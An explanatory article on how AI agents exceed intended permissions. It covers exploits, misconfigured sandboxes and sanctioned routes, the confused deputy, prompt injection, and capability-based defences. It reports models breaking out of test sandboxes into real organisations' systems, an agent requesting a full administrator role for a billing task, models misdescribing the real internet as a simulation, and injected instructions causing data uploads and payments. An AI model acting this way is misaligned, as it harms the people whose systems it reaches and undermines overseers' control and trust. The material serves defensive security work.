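# How AI agents gain permissions through sanctioned procedures

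## Three ways out of a sandbox, and the terms that tell them apart

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Agents need access to write and run code, search company files, send messages and set up accounts on cloud services. Whoever deploys an agent usually tries to follow the rule of least privilege, which is that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Sometimes the agent ends up with more. Security engineers use the term privilege escalation for gaining access, by any route, beyond what a system's owner intended. In 2026, AI agents did this by exploiting software flaws to break in. But an agent can also gain access by calling a tool it already has, collecting an approval, or acting on authority that somebody passed to it. When the system permits every step, the route is sanctioned, and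 there is no software flaw to patch.

### What an agent is made of

A language model on its own only produces text. The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, where, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains, it means a function that takes an observation and returns an action, over and over. Software around the model has to supply that loop. This software is the harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

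A tool call is model output in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as "read file" and the name of the file. The harness, not the model, decides whether to run the call, runs it, and adds the result to the text that the model works from next. Any limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgement must therefore be enforced by the harness or by the systems that the tools connect to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started with about the simplest arrangement possible, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The harness let the model read files freely but asked the user before the model wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network.

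A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the actions a model requests and restrict whether those actions can affect the outside world. Sandboxes vary considerably in strength. Claude Code's sandbox, built from features of the user's operating system, permits reading, confines writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code inside a complete virtual machine, where it can access only the folders the user has chosen to share. Anthropic calls the general approach containment. Engineers limit what the agent can do and rely less on watching what it does.

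### Principals, permissions and authority

The terms for who may do what are half a century old. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system recognises and can limit. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, also call it "the unit of accountability" because it is the entity that receives authorisations. A permission is a right that the system records as belonging to a principal, such as the right to read a certain file but not change it.

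Agents fit this scheme awkwardly. When an engineer runs an agent under their own account, a person and a model both make decisions, but the system treats them as one principal. Anthropic's engineers leave open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, though they suspect the answer will be a blend. Cowork already works somewhat like that. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent receives a token with reduced rights for one session, which can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

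A principal's authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs that act for it, so its authority can exceed its permissions. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference in *Paradigm Regained* with two imaginary users. Alice has permission to read a file of account records and to talk to Bob, who has no permission to read the file. If she sends him copies of the text, he can read the file's contents, although the system's records still list no right of his to the file and nobody has broken a rule. Bob then has the authority to read the contents without having permission to read the file.

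An administrator can look up Bob's permissions, but his authority also depends on how every program on a permitted path between him and the file behaves. From the records alone, the administrator can sometimes rule out Bob affecting the file, but can otherwise conclude only that he might. Similarly, an agent with no permission on the production database may still be able to alter it by starting a deployment script that does so. Because a language model's behaviour is hard to predict, adding one to the path tends to leave more cases uncertain.

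In 2003, Miller and Shapiro used Solitaire to show how much authority ordinary programs have. The game needs only a window to draw in and perhaps a file for the saved game, but on common operating systems it runs with all of its user's authority. It could search the user's email for things to sell while "playing only within the rules of your system". The operating system would be working as specified, so they did not regard this as a bug. A program can also do such damage without being malicious. In Norm Hardy's classic example, a compiler used its own permissions to overwrite a file that the person running it had no right to touch. Miller and Shapiro add that nobody has settled whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

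### An exploit, an open connection and a permitted step

These terms distinguish three ways an agent can get past its limits. The most familiar is the technical exploit, in which the agent breaks the isolation itself. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had done this during an internal test of their hacking skills. The models found and used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet from an environment designed to prevent it, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had turned down the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. It reported the flaw to the software's maker and tightened the controls on its own infrastructure.

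In response to the news, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found a boundary that people had set up wrongly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which made up three incidents, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the test environments. Anthropic stressed that its models had gone out by "an open path", whereas OpenAI's had needed a new vulnerability. Axios added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* saying that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape". In August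 Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

In practice, the two problems need different fixes. Someone has to discover and patch an unknown flaw, whereas a simple connection test before the run would have found the open network. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also counts "sandbox escapes" and "sandbox misconfigurations" separately. In recent evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, its automated monitors found no case of a model breaking through to forbidden outside resources. They did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

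On the sanctioned route, an agent gains permissions through an ordinary operation, such as assigning a role. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control over the entire account. An automated check that reviews actions before they run stopped the grant. The attempt did not depend on a flaw in the cloud provider's software or a connection that someone forgot to close, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented it. A person or program had to compare the access requested with the access the role would give. The case is evidence that a capable agent will propose such a step, but it is little evidence of how often one succeeds, because Anthropic describes it in only two sentences and the check prevented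 any harm.

### Four reasons for overstepping

Why would an agent do this? Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four possible reasons.

- **Overeagerness.** The agent has the user's goal right and takes more initiative than the user would approve. It uses a credential that it happened to come across, or deletes something that seemed to be in the way.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges how far its action reaches. It treats a shared resource as a test copy, or takes someone else's branch of the code for its own.
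- **Prompt injection.** Someone has hidden instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent follows them in place of the user's.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

The examples that Anthropic quotes from its internal log all fall under the first two, and even those two overlap. In one example, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. Anthropic classifies this as overeagerness, but it could equally be called a mistake.

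Suppose the check had let the billing role through. An overeager agent might have picked the administrator role so that nothing would fail later for lack of access. A mistaken one might have believed the role was narrower than it is. A hijacked agent might have taken the role's name from a planted instruction, and a misaligned one might have wanted the access for itself. In all four cases, the cloud provider's log would have the same entry, showing that an account with the right to assign roles assigned one. The log records who made the call, what the call was and whether the rules allowed it, but has no field for the reason. Anthropic makes this point about prompt injection, writing that once hostile content has steered an agent into sending data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". Exploits, by contrast, tend to leave unusual traces. OpenAI's security team connected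 its models to the Hugging Face intrusion after an alert about unusual credential activity, though this was some weeks after the agents had first got out.

The harness usually keeps a fuller record, a transcript of what the model read and the reasoning it wrote down. This helps when a planted instruction is visible in the transcript, but less when the instruction came through the user. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a task that someone else had written, and the agent sent out the colleague's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The transcript of such a run shows the rightful user making a request and the agent carrying it out.

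A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, largely because the models had kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September, it retracted much of this judgment. The models' reasoning had been biased towards the simulation explanation despite considerable evidence against it, and Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Researchers had rerun the models from points within the transcripts with altered evidence, and had examined the models' internal activity, which gave only weak indications. They settled on two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task.

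Neither fault fits neatly into the list of four reasons. The models stuck to the exercise, as an overeager agent would, and claimed to believe something false, as a mistaken one would. Anthropic still classes the behaviour as misalignment, although it found no goal beyond the assigned task. The four reasons are better read as explanations that can overlap. Which reason applies hardly matters for a check that runs before the action, since, as Anthropic observes, the defence is to block the action in every case, but it matters a great deal afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to retrain the model or filter what it reads.

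### Where the categories blur

The three ways out describe single steps more reliably than whole incidents. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a flaw in a package service that OpenAI had opened to them so they could install software. OpenAI later reported that agents had also used this service to leave messages for one another, and had used credentials that other people had left exposed on the public internet. That one incident involved a permitted service, somebody's carelessness and several real exploits. Anthropic's models reached the internet without an exploit, then broke into real systems by conventional means such as weak passwords.

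A permitted action sometimes exposes a configuration error. Cowork's sandbox allowed network traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The sandbox's designers had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations and overlooked that approving an address approves everything one can do there. Anthropic fixed the problem by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token. Whether to call the original list a misconfiguration or the upload a sanctioned route is partly a matter of taste.

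The billing case is open to the same dispute. A strict believer in least privilege would object that an agent with a small billing task should never have been able to grant administrator roles, so the error lay in the set-up. The objection has some merit, but a usable test is whether comparing the configuration with its written specification would have exposed the problem. The comparison would have exposed it in Anthropic's test environments, because the machines had internet access that the specification ruled out. It probably would not have done so for the billing role, because somebody in a company has to be able to appoint administrators, and a specification that allows this will look correct until an agent working for that person appoints the wrong one.

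## The confused deputy: a trusted program acting on someone else's request

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to serve a request from someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains the problem with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had lost some billing records about eleven years earlier, which convinced Hardy that operating systems needed a different way of granting access.

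### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare's engineers installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX named STAT. To let it write there, the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

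The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the output file for debugging information. The compiler requested write access to BILL, and the operating system opened the file because the compiler held the licence. The debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm.

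The operating system applied its rule correctly, and Hardy could not find a sensible check to add to the compiler. The compiler could not reasonably refuse to write to other directories, because people had good reasons to send output there. Refusing all of SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmer wrote the output code. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. In Hardy's account, the code was correct when the programmer wrote it and became wrong when somebody granted the licence. To notice this, the person granting the licence would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

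Hardy traced the trouble to the compiler having two sources of authority, the permissions of the user who ran it and those granted by its own licence. It needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's permissions to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which it was using when it asked to open a file. Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for permissions like these, which apply to whatever a program does without the program naming them.

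Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of its two authorities. A request to open BILL under the user's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting. The rules for opening a file had also become complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down. He came to favour capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the right to use it.

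### The formal condition and its gap

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, restate the problem for AI agents. They represent a system's permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) is in R if a may access or influence b. When an agent's action accesses a resource, the agent is a confused deputy if

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R,

where the user is the logged-in person who started the task.

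In their example, a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no permission to access the human resources database, so (user, database) is not in R. The agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks, so (agent, database) is in R. Running the query would meet both halves of the condition. The database would receive the request from an agent with the right to make it, much as Tymshare's operating system received one from a licensed compiler. According to Siu and colleagues, the agent should have recognised that it had to act with the user's permissions, and the query would then have failed.

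The framework's other checks could easily miss this. They test, among other things, whether the agent's actions serve the user's task and whether its instructions come from an authenticated source. Here a logged-in user asked for the salaries, and the query delivers them. Siu and colleagues class the case as a failure of source authorisation, but by their definition that property fails only when a source is unauthenticated. In practice, the system has to check the user's permissions separately.

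*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) adds that the deputy must act because of the request, which rules out coincidences. If the agent backs up the salary database every night and happens to do so while the user is logged in, the user's request did not cause the access. Hardy's compiler meets this stricter definition because the user had no right to write to BILL, the compiler did, and the user's request led the compiler to overwrite it.

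Taken literally, though, both definitions also count the compiler's writing of statistics as wrongdoing. The user has no right to write to STAT, but the compiler does, and running the compiler causes the write. The engineers wanted this, and many useful services work the same way. An agent might, for example, report average pay by department to people who may not open the salary database. These cases differ from abuse because someone with authority over the resource has decided to let requests trigger that particular use of the deputy's permissions. The formal condition is therefore more useful for finding where someone needs to make this decision than for defining wrongdoing.

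### How a cloud service shows whom it is acting for

Cloud providers routinely deal with confused deputies. *The confused deputy problem*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses an imaginary firm, Example Corp, that monitors cloud spending for many customers. Each customer sets up a role, a set of permissions that another account can temporarily take on, and allows Example Corp to use it. Role names are not secret, and if one customer gives Example Corp the name of another customer's role, the firm may access the wrong company's resources. AWS would see only a request from a firm that the role's owner had chosen to trust.

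To prevent this, Example Corp assigns each customer a unique identifier, the external ID, and includes it whenever it takes on a role for that customer. The role's owner adds a condition to the role that accepts only the owner's ID. If another customer asks Example Corp to use the role, the request carries that customer's ID, which doesn't match the condition, so AWS refuses it. Customers must not choose their own IDs, because one could then claim another's. Alibaba Cloud's *Use ExternalId to prevent the confused deputy problem* describes the same arrangement.

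AWS's own services can also become confused deputies. CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's account, can write its logs to storage in a different account. If the storage's owner lets CloudTrail write there without conditions, an outsider who knows the storage's name can have CloudTrail write the outsider's logs there too. AWS services therefore include in their requests information about the account and resource they are acting for, and the owner can choose to accept only requests made for a particular account.

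An external ID shows which customer Example Corp believes it is serving but doesn't prove that the belief is correct, so the role's owner still depends on the firm not to mix up its customers. It also protects only owners who choose to add the condition. But it indicates on whose behalf a request is made, which the compiler's request did not. This works because Example Corp's software can identify which customer each request came from.

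### When the deputy is a language model

An agent often doesn't know this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies three differences from the operating-system case. First, a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its whole prompt, whereas Hardy's compiler would have treated the same file name the same way every time. Second, authority comes from more places, which may include people, the company running the agent, other agents and outside services. Third, a hostile request may not look like a request, because it can be inside an email or document that the agent opens as part of its job.

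Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers. Layer 0 is the human user, and Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent and provides its credentials. Layer 2 is the orchestrator, the main agent, which plans the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents in Layer 3. Layer 4 contains the tool endpoints, such as databases, mailboxes and payment services. Authority should start with the user, stay within the operator's policy and narrow as it passes down the layers. A mailbox complicates this because the agent needs permission to read it, but strangers write much of its content.

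The review's invoice example involves all five layers. A user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains instructions to do something else, such as forward data or make a payment. The orchestrator passes these instructions to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The tool further down receives a valid credential and carries out the action. The service at the end of the chain can confirm who called it, but it cannot detect that content from Layer 4 led the orchestrator to exceed what the user had delegated and the operator allowed.

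The orchestrator treated the content of a message as an instruction and did not pass on the limit when it handed over the work. If it had passed on the limit, the payment would have failed even though the orchestrator had acted on the message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in which an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate.

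Whether the example meets the formal condition depends on who counts as the requester. If the requester is the sender of the message, the case fits *Proof-of-Continuity*, because the sender could not make payments from the account, the agent could, and the message led to one. But Siu and colleagues compare the agent's permissions with those of the logged-in user, who may well have the right to pay invoices. If the user does, the condition doesn't hold, and a system that checked the user's permissions would approve the payment. Siu and colleagues classify such cases as indirect prompt injection, which they define as following an instruction from an unauthenticated source to take an action that does not serve the user's task.

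Could an agent attach the requester's identity to each action, as Example Corp does? In principle this would be enough. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proves that no confused deputy can arise under two assumptions, which it calls complete mediation and causal attribution. Roughly, the system must check every effect, and it must present every effect that a request causes as a step of that request. No request can then produce an effect that goes beyond the authority at its origin. (This would also stop the compiler's statistics, unless the user's request carried the right to write them.)

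Causal attribution is the assumption that is difficult to meet with an agent. A model that has read a user's instruction and forty emails produces its next tool call from all of that text at once, and nothing in the call identifies which part prompted it. Siu and colleagues need the same information for their checks, so they assume a function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions. They call this function an oracle because it specifies the information a perfect check would need, and real systems can only approximate it.

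### Is prompt injection an authorisation failure?

Surapani and colleagues argue that indirect prompt injection is a variety of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on text from Layer 4 with the authority of Layer 0. They point out that the severity of an attack depends on what the agent can do at that moment, not on how sophisticated the text is. An agent that can only read and summarise might produce a misleading summary, but it can't pay anyone. They also doubt that training or filtering can be enough, since an attacker can try again. A failure rate of a few per cent may be tolerable when the result is poor text, but not when it is an irreversible payment.

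The security firm Quarkslab writes that the confused deputy problem "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue." Its example is a medical assistant that could disclose other patients' records because its lookup tool relied on the model to supply the right patient number. Quarkslab's fix changes the tool to take the patient's identity from the login session, so even a manipulated model can't open someone else's record.

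That remedy is sound only if the patient's own permissions are the right boundary, and they often aren't. A user who asks for a summary of invoices may also be allowed to pay them, so a check on the logged-in user would let a planted payment instruction through. Limiting the agent to what the task requires would help here, but it helps less when the task itself involves spending money.

Siu and colleagues give a good example of this last difficulty. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on a recipe website specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. Paying serves the task and the payment method is the user's own, but they call this a security violation because only the user should make that choice. Their combined formula, however, accepts an instruction from an outside source whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would allow the payment. Without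 some exception of this kind, an agent could not follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. To tell the two instructions apart, a system has to judge what the user meant to leave to the website, which a list of permissions doesn't usually record.

The main counter-view puts the fault in the model. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. David C compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, but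 calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix the classical problem, but they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection.

Experimental evidence suggests that the cause lies in the model. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the model's internal activity showed more confusion about the roles of different pieces of text. Permissions alone seem unlikely to produce that pattern. Training has not removed the weakness. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, reports that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs when a model judged the results, and 15.4% under a simpler automatic rule. These averages include older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, so they are a poor guide to how the best current models would do. *Trustworthy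 Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that existing defences reduce the risk only partially and offer no general solution, though it cautions that the studies behind this conclusion use different agents and attacks.

In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) treat the two faults separately. They call the model's failure to distinguish commands from content "instruction boundary collapse" and name it as the primary cause of indirect prompt injection. They reserve "confused deputy" for cases where an agent has tools, so that a misreading leads to a harmful action and not just bad text.

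This separation seems right, because either fault can persist without the other. A model that never mistook data for instructions could still hand over the salaries, since the user's request was a real instruction. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point with the history of the web, where access control remained a hard problem after developers had learned to prevent SQL injection. Conversely, if a system enforced permissions perfectly but its model followed planted text, the recipe website could still determine the payment method. Calling prompt injection an authorisation failure explains why it does much more damage in some systems than in others, but not why the model follows the planted text.

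The proposed remedies are more alike than the diagnoses. Surapani and colleagues want an independent check between untrusted content and any privileged action. If the whole problem were one of language understanding, they write, the defence would be a better classifier and an endless arms race. One of their rules is that an agent allowed to read untrusted content should not automatically keep the right to make changes in the same session. In the invoice example, the orchestrator would need fresh authorisation to make a payment after opening the inbox, whatever prompted the payment. Applying this rule does not require identifying which email influenced the model.

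David C starts from the opposite diagnosis but also relies mainly on limits that don't depend on the model. Under a rule the article takes from a discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model processing someone's information should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading mail from strangers would have only a stranger's access. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes injection as a failure to maintain a stable hierarchy of authority, and also recommends enforcing that hierarchy outside the model.

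The remaining disagreement is over how much such limits can achieve. Surapani and colleagues hope for a deterministic boundary, while David C expects some risk to remain and says that a system that can't tolerate it may be a bad use for a language model. For an agent that only summarises invoices, the boundary is easy to set and barely limits its usefulness. An agent that must both read and pay invoices can't follow either rule without stopping to ask for approval. Its operator must either have someone approve the payments or accept that a planted instruction will sometimes trigger one.

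## Capabilities: permissions that travel with the request

The idea of capabilities, which Hardy came to favour, was already two decades old when he wrote about it in 1988. Shapiro's *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004) credits the term to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, and gives the classical definition of a capability as an object's name paired with a set of access rights. Programs can't forge capabilities, so a request made with one carries its own permission, and the operating system doesn't have to work out whose permissions apply.

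### Two readings of the access matrix

In 1971 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists what that user may do with that resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use an example much like this one:

| | Password file | Mark's file | Message of the day |
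|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | nothing |
| Bob | read | nothing | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

If a system stores the table by column, each file has an access-control list. The list for the message of the day contains Bob and Carol. When a program asks for the file, the operating system checks whether the user the program is running for is on the list. A system can also store the table by row and give each program the capabilities in its row. Bob's program would hold one reference for reading the password file and another for reading the message of the day, but it would have no way to refer to Mark's file. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder compared the list to a guard who checks visitors' names, and the capability to a ticket that the guard accepts from anyone who presents it.

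Miller and colleagues call the equivalence of the two designs a myth, though many computer scientists accepted it because both designs can record the same table. The table is a snapshot that omits how permissions change and how a program specifies the file it wants. With access-control lists, a program specifies a file by name, and anyone can use a name even without a right to the file. In the capability systems that Miller and colleagues defend, a program can specify a file only by presenting a reference that already carries the right to use it.

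The designs also differ in how finely they can divide access among programs. Keeping an access-control list up to date is impractical if it has to name programs that start and stop all day. In practice the lists name user accounts, and every program a user runs gets the same access, which is why Solitaire can search its player's email. A capability system gives each running program its own permissions, so a user can start a program with access to only two files. Miller and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient for least privilege.

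### The compiler with capabilities

Tymshare's compiler could overwrite BILL because its licence covered the whole directory. With capabilities, the compiler would not have needed that licence. The engineers would have given it a single reference that permitted writing to the statistics file, STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would have passed the compiler a reference to an output file along with the source code.

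An honest user works much as before, creating a file, receiving a reference to it and passing that reference to the compiler. A user who names BILL is stopped before the compiler starts, because nobody has given them a reference that permits writing to that file. Passing the name alone doesn't work either, because the compiler has no reference to the directory where it would have to look the name up. The operating system therefore never receives the write request that it granted at Tymshare.

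In Miller and colleagues' simplified version of the story, the compiler does need to write to BILL. With capabilities, it would hold two references, its own for the billing records and the user's for the debugging output, and its code would use each for one purpose. The same arrangement works for the statistics file, STAT. The formal definitions of a confused deputy wrongly counted writing to STAT as abuse, but the compiler does so with a reference that the engineers gave it for that purpose, so the permission itself records their decision.

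Capabilities don't prevent bad programming. A compiler that accepted a name and then tried every reference it held until one worked would have the same flaw as the original. Miller and colleagues conclude that a program can act safely for someone else only if it keeps track of what each of its permissions is for.

### Narrowing a permission and taking it back

Attenuation means passing on a narrower permission than one holds. Suppose Carol can read and write a file and wants to let a colleague's program read it but not write to it. She can create a small intermediary program that forwards read requests and ignores write requests, and give the colleague's program a reference to the intermediary instead of the file.

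Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply a similar rule to AI agents, using signed tokens. A token permits an action *a* on a resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e*, and *d* further handovers. An agent may derive a new token from it only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

A supervising agent with a token for five reads of a customer database in the next thirty seconds could give a worker two reads in the next ten, but not six reads or one write. Because *d* must fall at every handover, the chain has to end. The rule is fairly crude. The resource must stay the same, so the supervisor can't narrow access from the whole database to one customer's record.

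Revocation also works through an intermediary. Suppose a manager lends a scheduling program access to a calendar. The manager gives the program a reference to a forwarder, which passes every request on to the calendar. The manager keeps a second reference that can switch the forwarder off. Once the forwarder is off, the program still has its reference but can't use it to reach the calendar. If the program had shared its access with another program, that program loses access as well, because it received only a reference to the forwarder. David Redell described this method in 1974.

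Forwarders suit programs that run on one system. For services spread across the internet, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued them. The service starts with a secret key K and computes a signature for the token:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. To add a restriction, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one,

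s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction),

and passes on the token with the restriction and s₁, but without s₀. Someone with a token for all their photo albums could add "only the holiday album" and "only until Friday" and send the result to a print shop. The shop could add a restriction of its own, but it could not remove one, because that would require an earlier signature that it never received. The photo service knows K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the request satisfies every restriction.

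A token of this kind is a string of characters, so a program can copy it into any message it sends. Suresh and Gao therefore tie each token to one agent and one session, and a gateway in front of the tools checks which agent is presenting it.

### The objections about confinement and revocation

Because capabilities are easy to copy, critics have long complained that nobody can control where they end up. W. E. Boebert made an influential version of this argument in 1984, using an example with two levels of secrecy. Bob, at the upper level, may read everything but write only to secret files. Alice, at the lower level, can write to an unclassified file, and she stores her capability for doing so in that file. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability, and can now copy secrets into the unclassified file.

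Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works on a system that treats capabilities as ordinary data, but most capability systems don't. Operating systems such as KeyKOS and EROS store capabilities separately from data, so permission to read a file's data gives no access to any capabilities kept there. On these systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, so an engineer can confine a group of programs by starting them with no references that lead outside the group.

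The other complaint is that nobody can take a capability back. This is literally true, but if the capability leads to a forwarder that passes requests on to the resource, the forwarder can cut off access by no longer passing them on. Miller and Shapiro trace the supposed proofs that capability systems can't revoke access or confine programs to an assumption that only the arrangement of permissions controls access. A forwarder controls access through its behaviour, which a table of permissions doesn't show.

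Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list post, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering each criticism with an extension to the capability model. The complaint has some merit, because neither forwarders nor separate storage follow from the 1966 definition. But Redell's forwarder was almost thirty years old by 2003, and Miller and colleagues could list many working systems that separated capabilities from data. They also concede that both criticisms hold for a looser model, in which capabilities resemble physical keys that people can copy and give to anyone. Signed certificates come close to that model, and so do the tokens that AI agents carry. Confinement therefore remains a concern for agents wherever a service accepts a token without checking who presents it.

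### Why access-control lists became the norm

Access-control lists have succeeded even though they invite confused deputies and capabilities prevent them. Miller and colleagues attribute the lists' appeal to administrators, who can list and reason about subjects they know, such as people. An administrator who wants to know who can read a payroll file looks at one list, and removes a former employee by deleting a line. In a capability system, the administrator would have to check every program that might hold a reference to the file. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that most real systems combined the two, with lists where people set permissions and tickets (capabilities) in the hardware underneath. Unix still does something similar when a program opens a file, checking the file's permissions and then giving the program a descriptor that Miller and colleagues consider nearly a capability.

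The reputation of capabilities probably played a part as well. Miller and colleagues quote researchers who cited the supposed flaws as reasons to avoid capabilities or add extra checks to them. In *Notice of New Thread*, Miller (2003) reported that the USENIX Security conference had rejected their rebuttal, and invited readers to discuss "our failure to convince".

Capabilities are also hard to program with. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites studies of CHERI, a processor design with capabilities in the hardware. Developers in those studies understood the principle but struggled to write working code. Alhindi built teams of AI agents on seL4, a small capability-based operating system kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness for certain configurations. Most existing agent software cannot run directly on seL4, which lacks the standard Unix environment that the software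 expects.

### When a model chooses which capability to use

The compiler's programmer decides once, in code, that debugging output goes to the user's file. An agent's model makes the equivalent decision at every step, after reading text that may come from an attacker. Capabilities limit which permissions the model can choose from, but a model that holds several may still confuse them and use one it properly holds for a purpose that nobody gave it.

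Alhindi measured how much this matters using AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in simulated settings such as a bank account or a workplace chat and plants hostile instructions in the data its tools return. With access to every tool function, agents running GPT-4o mini carried out the planted instruction in 48% of runs. When they held capabilities only for the functions that the task required, the rate fell to 7%. The models were as easy to fool as before, but the kernel refused all 2,095 calls they tried to make to functions for which they held no capability.

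All the attacks that still succeeded used functions that the user's task needed. About half paid the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. The capability for that function did not limit who could receive the money. In a harsher test, a script replaced the model and made every call that the attack required. The kernel stopped 73% of these attacks, and the rest used only functions that the task needed. Alhindi chose which functions to permit from the benchmark's reference solutions, so an operator who has to grant permissions before knowing the task would probably do worse. Without an attack, agents finished 58% of tasks with the limits and 68% without them, but with only 37 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

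The capability could be narrower. Just as the compiler's user handed over one particular file, a bank's customer could hand over permission to pay one particular company. This would restore the link between naming a recipient and having the right to pay it. It works if the customer knows the recipient beforehand. If the agent has to find the recipient in an invoice, the name comes from a document that a stranger may have written, and some program has to decide whether to turn that name into a permission.

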